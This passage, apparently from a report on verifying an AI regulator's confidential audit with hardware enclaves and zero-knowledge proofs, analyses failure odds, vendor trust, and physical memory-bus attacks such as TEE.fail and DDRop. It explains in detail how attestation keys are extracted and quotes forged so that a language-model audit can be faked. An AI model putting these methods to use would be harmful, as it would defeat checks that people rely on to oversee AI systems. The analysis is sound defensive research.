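| Readable guest memory | Integrity lost if the memory holds a signing key; confidentiality lost | Integrity survives; confidentiality lost | Integrity lost if the memory holds a signing key; filtered text and weights exposed | Integrity survives; confidentiality lost |
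| zkVM soundness bug | Integrity lost; confidentiality lost | Integrity lost; confidentiality survives | Integrity lost; confidentiality survives | Integrity survives; confidentiality survives |
| Dishonest chip maker | Integrity lost; confidentiality lost | Integrity survives; confidentiality lost | Integrity lost; filtered text and weights exposed | Integrity survives; confidentiality lost |

A leaked attestation key, which can't decrypt anything by itself, lets the cloud firm pose as a genuine trust domain and offer its own public key. The company then encrypts the logs for the firm instead of a trust domain. If the quote check is proved, a soundness bug has the same effect, because it lets the firm forge a proof that a suitable quote exists.

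Someone who can only read a trust domain's memory can't change the verdict directly. But many services create a signing key inside the TEE, attest it once and use it to sign every later result, so anyone who reads that key can sign false verdicts. The regulator can prevent this by requiring a new quote for each verdict, with a hash of the verdict in the report data.

The double check preserves integrity in every row because a false result has to pass both checks. If each check has a 1 per cent chance of failing and the failures are independent, both fail with a probability of 1 in 10,000. Confidentiality works the other way. If the enclave and the prover run on separate machines, both machines need the logs and either one can leak them. With a 1 per cent risk each, the chance of a leak is

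1 − 0.99<sup>2</sup> = 1.99 per cent

or about 1 in 50. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* makes the same point about running a workload with several operators: one honest operator can reveal a false result, but every operator that holds a secret is another place where it can leak. The regulator can also rerun an audit after finding a false verdict, whereas no proof can make leaked logs secret again.

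### Both required or either accepted

A system that has both kinds of evidence may still accept either one alone. This raises the risk of accepting a false result instead of lowering it. If each kind of evidence has an independent 1 per cent chance of letting a false result through, the combined chance is 1.99 per cent. However, accepting either one makes the system more reliable, because it can keep running when one prover breaks.

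Base, a network that settles its transactions on Ethereum, uses both rules. It held $7.4 billion in assets when Succinct's *Base Adds ZK Proofs to Base Azul with SP1* announced the new design. Base's *Proof System* describes a seven-day wait to settle a withdrawal with either a TEE proof or a zkVM proof, and a one-day wait with both. Base has since cut the longer wait to five days. During the wait, anyone can recompute the result and use a zkVM proof to overrule a false TEE proof. Base also automatically disables any prover that produces contradictory proofs.

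The longer path is safe only if the challenge works. A bug report that Immunefi published describes a mismatch in Base's software. The contract expected one checkpoint for every 30 blocks, but the official zkVM prover produced one for every 10, so the contract would have rejected the prover's challenges. A false TEE proof could then have survived the waiting period.

The regulator couldn't rely on challenges. Anyone can recompute Base's transactions because they are public, but the company's logs are private, so only the company could prove a "no violation" verdict wrong. The regulator should therefore require both the attestation and the proof where it can get them. It should also decide in advance what happens when one is missing, because requiring both gives the company two possible technical excuses for not producing a verdict.

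Combining the two also means waiting for the slower check, which developers may be unwilling to do. Peer, a payment service, replaced its cryptographic proofs of bank payments with a Nitro enclave and cut verification from about 30 seconds to less than one. TLSNotary (2026), which favours the proof-based method, accepts that this trade-off can be reasonable but points out that users' privacy then depends on the attestation.

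### When both checks fail together

The figure of 1 in 10,000 holds only if the two checks fail independently. If there is also a 0.5 per cent chance of an event that defeats both, the total risk is about 0.51 per cent, or 1 in 196. Looking for shared weaknesses is therefore more useful than making either check slightly stronger.

Taiko, another Ethereum network, has argued that proof systems built on very different assumptions are unlikely to share bugs. But its own rules didn't always require such a mix. They required two proofs from a set of four provers, two using SGX and two using zkVMs. L2BEAT, a site that tracks these networks, noted that the two SGX proofs alone were enough. Those proofs came from different client programs, which protected against a bug in one program but not against a failure in SGX or in the way Taiko used it.

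In June 2026 an attacker took about $1.7 million from Taiko. BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) explains that the team had accidentally published the private key it used to sign its SGX software. The attacker used this key to start the approved program in debug mode, which leaves the program's memory unprotected. Taiko's contract checked the signatures and the measurement but not the debug flag, so the attacker could register the program as a genuine prover, read the program's own signing key from memory and sign a false state of the network.

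BlockSec's account doesn't identify the second proof. If a zkVM proof had been mandatory, the attacker would have had to defeat a zkVM too. L2BEAT's *Taiko Alethia* reports that Taiko has required a zkVM proof since August 2026.

For the regulator, the most likely shared weakness is the program. If the filter has a bug, the enclave and the zkVM will both run the buggy filter and agree on the wrong answer. Succinct warns that its double check doesn't protect against such bugs. A compiler error has the same effect, and so might a mistake in how SP1 represents memory, if the emulator repeats it. The regulator could reduce this risk by having two teams write the filter separately and running one version in each system, but then even harmless differences between the versions would cause mismatches.

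Whoever controls the verifiers can also defeat both checks. According to *Native proof verification*, one group of key holders can upgrade all six contracts that Taiko's proof system uses. The regulator's equivalent of these contracts is the computer on which it checks the quote and the proof.

The two checks can also depend on related mathematics. Intel signs its certificates with elliptic-curve cryptography, so a large quantum computer could break them along with the Groth16 and Plonk wrappers. On 6 December 2026, Ethereum Foundation researchers warned that BN254, one of the elliptic curves involved, "should now be treated as insecure" against ordinary computers. White notes in *Assume it's cooked* that they didn't explain the weakness or what resources an attack would take. Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* that the foundation considers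 the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe.

SP1 and RISC Zero both use BN254 in their wrappers for Ethereum. If attackers can forge those wrappers, a proof on Ethereum that a quote was checked no longer shows that the quote exists, and SP1-2FA depends entirely on the enclave and its administrator. Base's rule would also be at risk, because it lets a zkVM proof override a TEE proof. This gives the regulator another reason to accept only the hash-based proof.

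## How much trust moves to the chip makers?

No current proof covers the regulator's language model, so the verdict depends on the hardware and the companies that make it. Gloria Z points out that anyone who can certify a new attestation key doesn't need to steal one from a chip. Intel has this power because it certifies the keys of all its processors.

### What a dishonest maker could do

If Intel wanted to help the cloud firm fake a clean verdict, it could generate a key on a laptop, certify it as belonging to a new Xeon processor and give it to the firm. The firm could then sign quotes with the measurements the regulator expects, and all six of the regulator's checks would pass. As with a stolen attestation key, the firm could also obtain the logs and the weights by offering its own public key.

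Intel also signs the firmware beneath every trust domain, including microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor executes instructions. The table lists a dishonest chip maker's main options.

| What the maker does | Result | What an outsider might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies a key that no chip holds | Forged quotes for any software | A certificate that matches no real chip |
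| Keeps a copy of a real chip's provisioning secret | Forged quotes in that chip's name | Almost nothing, since the certificate is genuine |
| Signs a malicious TDX module | Access to trust domains on machines that load it | An unfamiliar module hash in the quote |
| Signs malicious microcode | The same access, plus false measurements | Very little, since Intel encrypts its microcode |
| Lists a flawed version as up to date | A known weakness stays open | Researchers demonstrating the attack |
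| Builds a flaw into the silicon | Lasting access to every chip of that design | Little, unless someone takes the chip apart |

The regulator can guard against a malicious TDX module by accepting only module hashes it has approved. It should do the same for the quoting enclave, whose hash is in the quote and can be compared with the published build. Intel's standard check identifies that enclave by its signer, product number and version, so a second build with the same details would pass. Intel re-signs these enclaves from time to time, and its release notes record one version in which it re-signed all of them. Microcode is harder to check, because malicious microcode could falsify the report.

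Some of these failures can result from carelessness alone. Google researchers reported in 2025 that many AMD processors accepted microcode AMD had not signed, because AMD had built its signature check around an example key from a public standard. A machine's administrator could therefore install their own microcode until AMD issued a fix.

### Which secrets Intel keeps

Intel burns two root secrets into the fuses of each processor that supports SGX. One of them, the Root Seal Key, protects data that an enclave stores on disk. Customers have to trust Intel's statement that it generates this key at random and removes all traces of it from its own systems after burning it in.

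The other secret, the Root Provisioning Key, matters more for attestation because the processor derives its certified key from it. heise online's *Intel encryption technology SGX* reports that, according to older documentation, Intel generates this key for each processor and stores a copy in secure hardware. It adds that Intel no longer documents the key. Intel's assurance about deletion covers only the Root Seal Key.

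*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* infers that Intel and AMD "almost certainly" keep the root keys of every processor they ship, because provisioning requires them. It calls this speculative, but for Intel the evidence is fairly strong. The owner of a single-processor server can get a certificate by sending Intel an identifier and a set of firmware version numbers, so Intel must be able to derive the right public key for each version without contacting the processor. For servers with several processors, a setting determines whether Intel's service stores the platform's root keys and derives the public keys from them.

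If Intel stored a processor's provisioning secret, it could impersonate that processor. It could not use the secret to decrypt the processor's memory, because the hardware generates a new random key for each trust domain. Intel can already certify new keys, so the main advantage of using an old one is stealth, because the forged quote would come with a real chip's certificate. Thieves could also try to steal the stored secrets, and courts could order Intel to hand them over.

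Mithril Security's *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw* explains that outside researchers had to use Intel's patents to reconstruct how the fuses protect these secrets. The patents describe a further key, held in the circuitry, that encrypts the fuse keys. When the researcher Mark Ermolov read out fuse keys from a low-cost Intel processor, he got only the encrypted versions, which are useless without that further key.

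### Who signs for an Arm chip or a GPU?

Arm can't forge a CCA token because it doesn't hold any of the signing keys. It could introduce a flaw into the architecture or the reference firmware, but it publishes both, so other companies and researchers can look for mistakes.

The chip maker has most of the powers Intel has with TDX. It certifies the chip's keys, builds the Monitor and the Realm Management Monitor, and says which firmware hashes are good. It may start from Arm's open reference code but can change that code before signing it. A regulator that accepts CCA tokens therefore has to judge each maker separately: Microsoft for Cobalt 200, NVIDIA for Vera, and Fujitsu for the server processor it is developing.

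A cloud operator that makes its own chips can hold more power than one that buys them. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that defeating the whole system takes both the operator's control over the machine's traffic and the vendor's keys. With TDX on Azure, Microsoft controls the traffic and Intel holds the keys. If Microsoft offered realms on its own Cobalt 200 chips, it would have both.

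A GPU adds another signer. If NVIDIA certified a fake GPU, the software in the trust domain would open an encrypted session with it and send it the weights and the filtered logs. Intel could not prevent this even if it were honest, so an audit that runs on an Intel processor and an NVIDIA GPU fails if either company is dishonest.

### Secret orders and government influence

A government could order an honest chip maker to cheat. The critics' usual example is the national security letter, a US demand for records that comes with a gag order. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that over 11,000 were issued in 2023 and suggests that one could force a chip maker to disclose its keys. Such a use is doubtful, because the laws authorizing these letters cover records such as subscriber and billing details.

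Court orders have gone further. In 2013 a US court ordered Lavabit, an encrypted email service, to hand over the private key that protected all its users' connections, and barred its founder from discussing the order. He closed the service. In 2016 a court ordered Apple to write and sign software that would help the FBI unlock an iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no appeals court decided whether the government could force a company to sign software. An order to sign a malicious TDX module would raise the same question.

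The US government is also a large shareholder in Intel. In August 2025 it agreed to take 433.3 million shares, which Intel described as a 9.9 per cent stake, in return for releasing $8.9 billion in grants. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, sets out the terms:

- **Escrow.** About 159 million of the shares went into escrow. The government gets them as it makes payments to Intel under Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the Defense Department that is unrelated to SGX enclaves. If any shares remain in escrow when the payment period ends, the government gets half of them without paying more and loses the other half. Intel reported that 143 million were still in escrow in June 2026.
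- **Voting.** The Commerce Department must normally vote as Intel's board recommends. It may vote as it wishes on anything that would seriously harm Intel's relationship with the government. The stake carries no board seat, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).
- **Warrants.** The government can buy about 241 million more shares at $20 each if Intel's share of its own chip-manufacturing business falls below 51 per cent within five years. Intel does not expect this to happen.

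The full holding is about 8.4 per cent of the roughly 5.2 billion Intel shares that existed in mid-2026. It was worth about $24 billion in early November, according to *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026). None of these terms gives the government access to Intel's keys or a say in its engineering.

The government's informal influence may matter more than its votes. Stan (2026), in *‘Rejection will have consequences’*, describes documents from a shareholder's lawsuit over the deal. According to Intel's notes, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's finance chief that it would be a mistake to think of the offer as a negotiation. The lawyer also warned that rejecting it would have consequences he could not predict. Intel's lawyers say the board did negotiate and won better terms. A judge is due to hear the case on 10 December 2026.

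NVIDIA's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive in November 2026 after input from senior US officials, as Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*. The president had publicly called for Huang's reinstatement the day before.

Neither episode involved attestation, but they suggest that both companies behind the regulator's evidence would find it hard to refuse the US government. The audited company also has reason to worry, because if the regulator is a US agency, the US government could press the chip makers to expose logs that the audit was supposed to keep private.

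### The vendors' case

The vendors can argue that they have given up some control. Intel provides open-source software that lets customers run their own attestation service, using certificates, revocation lists and patch information that Intel supplies. Intel needn't see individual quotes or know which audit they belong to. It has also added a feature that lets the platform's owner decide which enclaves can start, which Intel used to decide.

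Outsiders can examine some of the firmware. Intel publishes the source of the TDX module, and Google spent nine months reviewing the first version with Intel's help. The review confirmed ten security issues, which Intel fixed before it released the final product.

Intel also has a strong commercial reason to stay honest. Sales outside the US made up 76 per cent of its revenue in 2024, and Intel warns in its filing that the US government's stake in the company could lead to restrictions abroad. Evidence that it had forged attestations for the government would do far more damage. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* quotes Dionna Glaze, who worked on confidential computing at Google, making a similar argument about cloud providers. Glaze says a single whistleblower could destroy a business worth billions, and that the technology's real purpose is to make compelled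 disclosure too expensive.

This argument is persuasive for a backdoor in every chip, which many engineers would have to know about and any customer might discover. It is much weaker for a single false certificate, because only a few people would need to know about it and perhaps only the regulator and the company would ever receive it.

### Public logs, open designs and physical fingerprints

A public log of processor certificates would make a single false one harder to hide. The major web browsers already require website certificates to appear in public logs, where a site's owner can spot one that it didn't request. If chip makers published their certificates in the same way, the regulator could reject any that were missing from the log. But an invented processor has no owner to complain about its certificate, so someone would have to compare the log with operators' signed lists of their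 machines. A log also couldn't reveal a forgery that used a real chip's stored secret.

A simpler safeguard would be to log firmware publicly. If the regulator accepted only TDX modules whose hashes and source code were public, Intel couldn't give one cloud firm a malicious version without publishing it for researchers to examine.

Open hardware designs address flaws in the chip itself. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a root of trust, a small block of circuitry that measures the first firmware and protects the chip's identity keys. Gloria Z notes that commercial products, including Chromebooks, already use some open designs of this kind. Anyone can look for mistakes in them, but reading a design doesn't show that the factory built it faithfully. An inspector could visit the factory, but Gloria Z points out that this only moves the trust to the inspector. These blocks also don't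 include the memory encryption and page checks that isolate a confidential VM, and the design of that circuitry is usually secret.

Caliptra offers some protection if the chip maker has kept copies of a chip's secrets. The chip's owner can add random data, and the chip uses it to derive a second identity that the maker cannot reproduce. In the regulator's case the owner is the cloud firm, so the regulator would want signatures under both identities. A forger would then need help from both the chip maker and the cloud firm.

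A more ambitious proposal is a separate "guarantee processor" that sits in a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors everything that enters or leaves an AI chip. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that proponents of the processor recommend building it on OpenTitan or Caliptra. One enclosure is easier to protect than circuitry spread across a chip, but it is also a single point of failure, and the effect on performance is unknown. Ansari also cites an estimate that on-chip metering, a related idea, would take 18 months to 4 years to develop, and that the chips would take another 4 years to become widespread.

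Physically unclonable functions would remove the need for the maker to put a secret into the chip, so the maker would have no injected key to copy. They use tiny, uncontrollable differences between circuits from the same production line. Each time the chip starts, it measures its own differences, corrects for noise and derives a key.

Gloria Z presents these functions as a way to avoid trusting the maker about where keys come from, but they solve only part of that problem. A public key looks the same whether it came from a chip's physical variations or from a laptop. Someone still has to certify that the key belongs to a chip, and a dishonest maker could certify one generated on a laptop. Independent witnesses could watch each chip produce its key and also sign the certificate, but no major server processor comes with such signatures.

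### Requiring different makers to agree

The regulator could instead run the audit on processors from several makers, for example Intel with TDX and AMD with SEV-SNP, and accept the verdict only if all of them agree. Suppose there are *n* makers, and each has an independent probability *p* of being compromised. As with the double check, a false verdict needs all of them to fail, while a leak needs only one:

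P(false verdict) = *p*<sup>*n*</sup>

P(leak) = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

With three makers and a 1 per cent risk for each, the chance of a false verdict falls to one in a million. But the chance of a leak rises to 2.97 per cent, because every maker's machine holds the logs and the weights.

In practice the makers are not independent. The Intel and AMD servers would probably both use NVIDIA GPUs, so a false GPU certificate could defeat both runs. All three companies are also American, and Gloria Z thinks it would probably be unacceptable for an international treaty to rely only on vendors from one country. The runs would also need a model that gives exactly the same answers on different hardware, such as the integer version the regulator might use for proofs.

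Splitting the secrets among the makers would restore confidentiality in principle. The regulator could divide the key to its weights into three shares that are useless separately, and give one to each maker's machine. This works for storage, but to run the model, either one machine must reassemble the key or all three must use multi-party computation, which needs gigabytes of traffic per token for a large model.

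Rechecking only a sample is a compromise that takes less computation. In the earlier example, the filter selects 1,000 log entries, the model would flag 40, and more than 10 counts as a violation. The Intel machine labels all the entries and commits to the labels. The regulator then picks 100 entries at random for the AMD machine to label again. To hide the violation, a cheat must change at least 30 labels, and the sample will include at least one of them about 96 per cent of the time. The AMD machine holds the weights but receives only a tenth of the filtered entries. The method is much weaker in close cases. If the model would flag only 11 entries, the cheat needs to change just one label, and the sample will miss it nine times out of ten.

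### Signatures that a quantum computer could forge

Someone with a large quantum computer could forge the elliptic-curve signatures on Intel's certificates and quotes, and so gain many of the powers of a dishonest chip maker. NVIDIA's GPUs also use elliptic-curve signatures. In 2024 the US standards agency NIST published quantum-resistant alternatives, including the signature method ML-DSA.

Software updates could replace part of the system. Intel can issue new certificates and sign a new quoting enclave, and in principle its software could derive a quantum-resistant key from the secret already in the fuses. But the processor checks the lowest layers of firmware against a public key that Intel fixed in the silicon, and NVIDIA fuses the GPU's signing key into the chip. Replacing either key would require new hardware. Version 2 of Caliptra includes circuits for ML-DSA, so chips that adopt it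 could switch to quantum-resistant signatures.

A 2024 draft timetable from NIST would end the use of elliptic-curve signatures by 2035. Many of today's servers will be out of service by then, but their certificates would remain a risk if verifiers still accepted them, because an attacker who recovered the root key could certify processors of any age that don't exist.

The regulator needs quantum-resistant encryption sooner than quantum-resistant signatures, because an eavesdropper can record the encrypted logs and weights now and decrypt them once a capable quantum computer exists. The software in the trust domain generates the encryption key pair, so the regulator can add a quantum-resistant method such as ML-KEM without waiting for Intel. The signature on a quote only has to resist forgery until the regulator checks it. If the quote might be needed as evidence years later, the regulator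 should publish its hash in a dated public record now, because it could otherwise be impossible to tell the old quote from a new forgery.

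## Which physical attacks on enclaves still work?

Even if Intel never abuses its power to certify keys, the cloud firm still has physical access to the regulator's server, which is in the firm's building. Between September 2025 and September 2026, academic researchers published four attacks that exploit such access. Each uses an interposer, a small board placed between the processor and a memory module to observe or alter the traffic. The attacker must also control the host, as the cloud firm does.

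The attacks exploit weaknesses in memory encryption hardware, which Intel has indicated it cannot change with an update. A vulnerable server will therefore probably stay vulnerable until it is replaced.

### Repeated ciphertext and stale data

SGX on PC processors supported at most 512 MB of encrypted memory, while the server version supports up to 1 TB. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) traces two weaknesses of server TEEs to this increase in memory. The encryption is deterministic, so writing the same data to the same address produces the same ciphertext, and nothing guarantees that data read from memory is the latest version written. TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP share both weaknesses.

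Take a memory cell that holds the model's label for the current log entry, 0 for "no violation" and 1 for "violation". The processor stores

*c* = *E*<sub>*K*</sub>(*a*, *m*)

where *K* is the secret key, *a* the address and *m* the data. Suppose that at this address 0 becomes 9C and 1 becomes 41. An observer who records 9C, 9C, 41, 9C can't decrypt anything, but can see that the third label differs from the others. If the observer also knows that the program sets the cell to 0 when it starts, then 9C must mean 0, and the observer can read every label without the key.

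Real encryption uses 16-byte blocks, which have too many possible values to list. But the observer only needs to recognise the values the program is likely to store at that address, and some data has few likely values.

To see why freshness matters, suppose another cell counts the violations. The processor writes 0 at the start and 11 at the end, over the regulator's limit of 10. If an attacker discards the second write, the cell still contains the ciphertext of 0. The processor decrypts it correctly and reports no violations.

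The processor keeps recently used data in its own cache, where an interposer can't reach it, but an attacker who controls the host can force the data out to the memory modules.

### Four attacks in a year

The attacks target two generations of memory modules, DDR4 and the newer DDR5. In the table, the times for WireTap and TEE.fail come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, and the costs of the two DDR4 attacks come from The Hacker News (2025). The Xeon generations come from Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025).

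| Attack | Memory | Affected systems | Cost of equipment | Physical access | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (September 2025) | DDR4 | SGX on third-generation Xeon | About $1,000 | Under 45 minutes | Stolen SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM (September 2025) | DDR4 | SGX on third-generation Xeon; AMD SEV | Under $50 | Limited; no time given | Access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | DDR5 | SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | Under $1,000 | About 15 minutes | Stolen key that can certify forged TDX quotes |
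| DDRop (September 2026) | DDR5 | TDX and server SGX; AMD SEV-SNP | $159 | Minutes to install the board | Forged TDX launch measurement |

In *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (2020), Lee, Jung and colleagues had already monitored a server's memory traffic to see which addresses an SGX program used and work out its pattern of memory access. Chuang and colleagues say that earlier work put the cost of the equipment for this kind of attack at about $170,000. At that price, a vendor could reasonably argue that few people would attempt it.

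WireTap reduced the cost of such an attack to about $1,000 with second-hand parts. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University recorded encrypted data on its way to memory, matched repeated ciphertexts to likely values and recovered a server's attestation key. With a forged attestation, they joined the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain with private transactions, and received the seed from which the network derives its keys. The researchers advise such networks not to admit arbitrary machines as trusted members.

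The Battering RAM interposer redirects memory addresses instead of recording data. It makes two addresses lead to the same memory cell, so an attacker can reach protected data through an address that the processor treats as harmless. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham developed the attack, which KU Leuven says followed their BadRAM attack of 2024. Intel and AMD had fixed BadRAM in software, but the fixes didn't stop an interposer from redirecting addresses while the server was running.

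Newer hardware gives some protection against Battering RAM. DDR5 sends its commands in a different format, which makes this way of redirecting addresses impractical. Intel (2025) also recommends TDX's cryptographic integrity mode, which is available on fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 processors with performance cores, but not on the third-generation processors that the attack targeted.

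### How TEE.fail extracts a key

TEE.fail extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in the servers that the regulator is likely to use. Chuang and colleagues slowed the memory down so that old recording equipment, which wasn't built for DDR5, could keep up. They then recorded the memory traffic while one of Intel's enclaves generated a signature.

For each signature, the enclave picks a secret random number *k* and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. To save time, it first computes a table of multiples of the point, then uses the entries that correspond to the digits of *k*. Because the encryption is deterministic, the researchers could match ciphertexts to find which entries the enclave had used, and so recover *k*.

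Knowing *k* for a single signature reveals the private key *d*. The signature consists of two public numbers, *r* and *s*, where

*s* = *k*<sup>−1</sup>(*z* + *rd*) mod *n*

Here *z* is the hash of the message and *n* is a public constant. Rearranging gives *d* = (*sk* − *z*)/*r* mod *n*. In a toy version with *n* = 101, *z* = 5, *r* = 10 and *s* = 25, an observer who learns that *k* = 3 can calculate *d* = (75 − 5)/10 = 7.

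The stolen key was the provisioning key of a machine that Intel's check rated as fully up to date. The researchers used it to certify their own attestation keys and could then sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer. A forger with the provisioning key can also get around one of the regulator's precautions, accepting only a published build of the quoting enclave. The key signs the part of the quote that contains that enclave's hash, so the forger can copy the approved hash.

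Stronger protection for Intel's own enclaves wouldn't solve the problem. In a separate attack on Secret Network, the team extracted a node's private key from the network's enclave without using a stolen provisioning key. They could then obtain the network's master key.

They also extracted signing keys from a confidential VM on an AMD Zen 5 processor. AMD had added a feature that hides ciphertext from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide the ciphertext from a board on the memory bus. The VM was running OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library whose signing code is constant-time, meaning its running time and memory accesses don't depend on the secret. This didn't stop the attack, because the attack compares the contents of memory.

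### Passing NVIDIA's attestation with an unprotected workload

TEE.fail extracted no keys from NVIDIA's GPUs. But the regulator relies on the CPU quote to know that software inside the confidential VM has checked which GPU is doing the work.

A forged quote removes that assurance. The cloud firm could run the pipeline on an ordinary server and forward the regulator's nonce to a properly protected GPU elsewhere, perhaps a rented one. That GPU would return a genuine signed report. The firm could then put the report's hash in the forged quote, and the two documents would appear to belong together.

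Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the weakness with dstack, Phala's software for running applications in TDX. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from another computer as their own. Two applications, including a front end for a language model, passed the check while running without TEE protection. In the regulator's case, the firm could read the weights as they arrived, replace the model with a smaller one, or skip the model and return "no violation".

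### How DDRop works without stealing a key

DDRop uses an interposer board to change what a DDR5 server reads from memory, whereas earlier DDR5 interposers could only observe memory traffic. The board runs at full memory speed and makes a module discard a write without the processor detecting it. Its developers have published the design, and the parts cost $159 per system in a batch of ten, excluding design and assembly work. Once the board is installed, the rest of the attack runs in software.

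In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) took control of TDX's secure page tables by dropping writes. When the host supplies memory for a new table, the TDX module fills it with empty entries. If the interposer drops those writes, the old contents remain. The researchers had prepared these to decrypt to page-table entries of their choice, so a trust domain under their control could then reach any physical address in the server. This step worked every time.

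In TDX's default mode, logical integrity, an attacker could also target someone else's trust domain. The attacker didn't have the victim's encryption key, so whatever they wrote to the domain's control data decrypted to random bits. One of those bits turns debugging on, so each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of success, and four attempts gave about a 94 per cent chance of at least one success. With debugging on, the host could read the victim's memory in plain text through the TDX module and then restore the original control data. The victim's attestation showed no change.

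Cryptographic integrity mode blocks this attack on another trust domain, because data written with the wrong key fails the checksum. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) confirms that the researchers demonstrated the attack only in the default mode. A regulator that can choose the mode should therefore ask for cryptographic integrity, which would keep this attack from reading the logs and weights in a genuine trust domain.

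The forged launch measurement works in both modes. The attacker starts a trust domain with malicious software and changes its recorded MRTD to the value that the regulator expects. The MRTD is in control data encrypted with that trust domain's key. Since the attacker writes through the same trust domain, the processor encrypts the false value with the correct key and adds a correct checksum. The stale page table also passes the checksum test, because the dropped write left both the old data and its old checksum in place. The checksum can detect data written with another key, but not unauthorized writes made with the correct key or old data that should have been replaced.

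If the MRTD is false, the RTMRs can't be trusted either, because malicious virtual firmware can start a different kernel and extend the RTMRs with the approved kernel's hashes. The TDX module puts these values in its report, and Intel's enclaves sign the quote with genuine keys. The cloud firm could then receive the weights and logs directly.

### One key for any measurement on any machine

An attacker who has extracted a provisioning key with TEE.fail no longer needs the server it came from. The cloud firm could buy a second-hand Xeon server, extract its key in a private laboratory and forge quotes for years without touching the regulator's server. Each forged quote would pass all six of the regulator's checks.

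The forgeries work until Intel revokes the certificate, which it can do only after it learns of the theft. Because the provisioning key depends on the firmware version, a regulator that required the latest version would eventually reject the stolen key. But anyone who still had the server could install the update and extract the new key.

A relying party that accepts any genuine Intel processor is especially exposed to leaked keys. If it accepts a million processors, and each has an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of losing its key, at least one key will almost certainly leak. If it accepted only 20 named processors, the risk of a leak would be about 0.02 per cent. That restriction requires evidence of where each machine is and who controls it, and the evidence wouldn't stop DDRop if the interposer was in an approved machine.

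DDRop is less convenient for a forger than a stolen key, because the board has to be in the server when the server produces the false report, and an inspector might find it. A stolen key leaves nothing to find on the machine that appears to have signed the quote.

The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence of anyone using TEE.fail outside research. As with forged proofs, this is only mildly reassuring. The parts are cheap, but the attacks also require skill and control of the host, so not just any data-centre technician could carry one out. A cloud firm, however, already controls the host and could hire someone with the skills.

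### What Intel and AMD say about physical attacks

Intel and AMD don't dispute that the 2025 attacks work, but say their products were never meant to stop them. In its statement on WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel cites a 2021 document on the limits of its memory encryption. It says the encryption gives limited confidentiality and "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities". Intel therefore didn't plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It took the same position on TEE.fail.

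Intel had already addressed the principle behind DDRop in its statement, a year before DDRop was published. The security company Fortanix had privately described a possible attack that used an interposer to replay old data, and Intel treated this as out of scope too.

AMD responded similarly to TEE.fail, saying in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations, because physical attacks are outside the scope of SEV-SNP.

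Chuang and colleagues acknowledge that vendors designed server TEEs for data centres where the operator provides physical security, but reply that many applications use them specifically to avoid trusting the operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues make the same objection. They suggest that an employee or contractor could install the board, someone could tamper with memory modules during delivery, or a government could demand physical access.

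Intel recommends keeping servers in physically secure places and advises relying parties to find out how well the operator protects them. A large data centre can be hard for an outsider to get into. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes armed guards, biometric locks and six layers of access control at Google's sites. It argues that installing an interposer would involve a chain of people, any of whom could leave traces or report it. But KU Leuven says an attacker can carry out Battering RAM without leaving any trace. Both could be right, because people could witness an attack that leaves the server's records unchanged.

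The guards reassure the regulator only if it trusts the cloud firm that employs them. The regulator was concerned that the firm might help a paying customer, and the firm can authorise its own technician to open the server. The vendors' scope statements match their technical documents but exclude one of the main adversaries in this audit. TDX still makes a secret attack harder than on an ordinary server, where an administrator could read the logs from a keyboard.

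### What a repair would cost

Software can hide some repeated values by mixing fresh random data into secrets before storing them. TEE.fail recommends such countermeasures but says they would probably add substantial overhead. They also wouldn't restore freshness, so a full repair needs new hardware.

One solution is to give each 64-byte line of memory a counter that increases with every write. The processor would store

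*c* = *E*<sub>*K*</sub>(*a*, *v*, *m*)

where *v* is the counter. In the earlier example, two labels of 0 would then have different ciphertexts. The processor would also include the counter in the line's checksum, so an old line wouldn't match the current counter.

The counters would have to be in memory, where an attacker could restore an old counter along with the old line. An integrity tree prevents this by using a second layer of counters to protect the first, a third to protect the second, and so on until the last few counters fit inside the processor, where an interposer can't change them.

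This protection takes up memory and adds traffic. With 8-byte counters in groups of eight, the tree would need

1/8 + 1/64 + 1/512 + … = 1/7

of the size of the protected memory, or about 146 GB for 1 TB, in addition to the checksums. To check one line, the processor might have to fetch 11 others, compared with 7 for a memory of 512 MB. A cache would avoid many of these fetches, but a cache of the same size covers a much smaller part of the larger tree. A language model reads a lot of data, so the regulator would probably notice the difference if the model ran on the CPU. If the weights were in a GPU's own memory, the cost would affect mainly loading, filtering and other work on the CPU.

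*SecDDR* (2022) proposes a lower-overhead approach, which protects the interface between the processor and the memory module. If the two authenticated their messages to each other, a board between them couldn't drop a write without detection. This would require changes to both the processor and the memory modules, so the companies that make them would have to cooperate.

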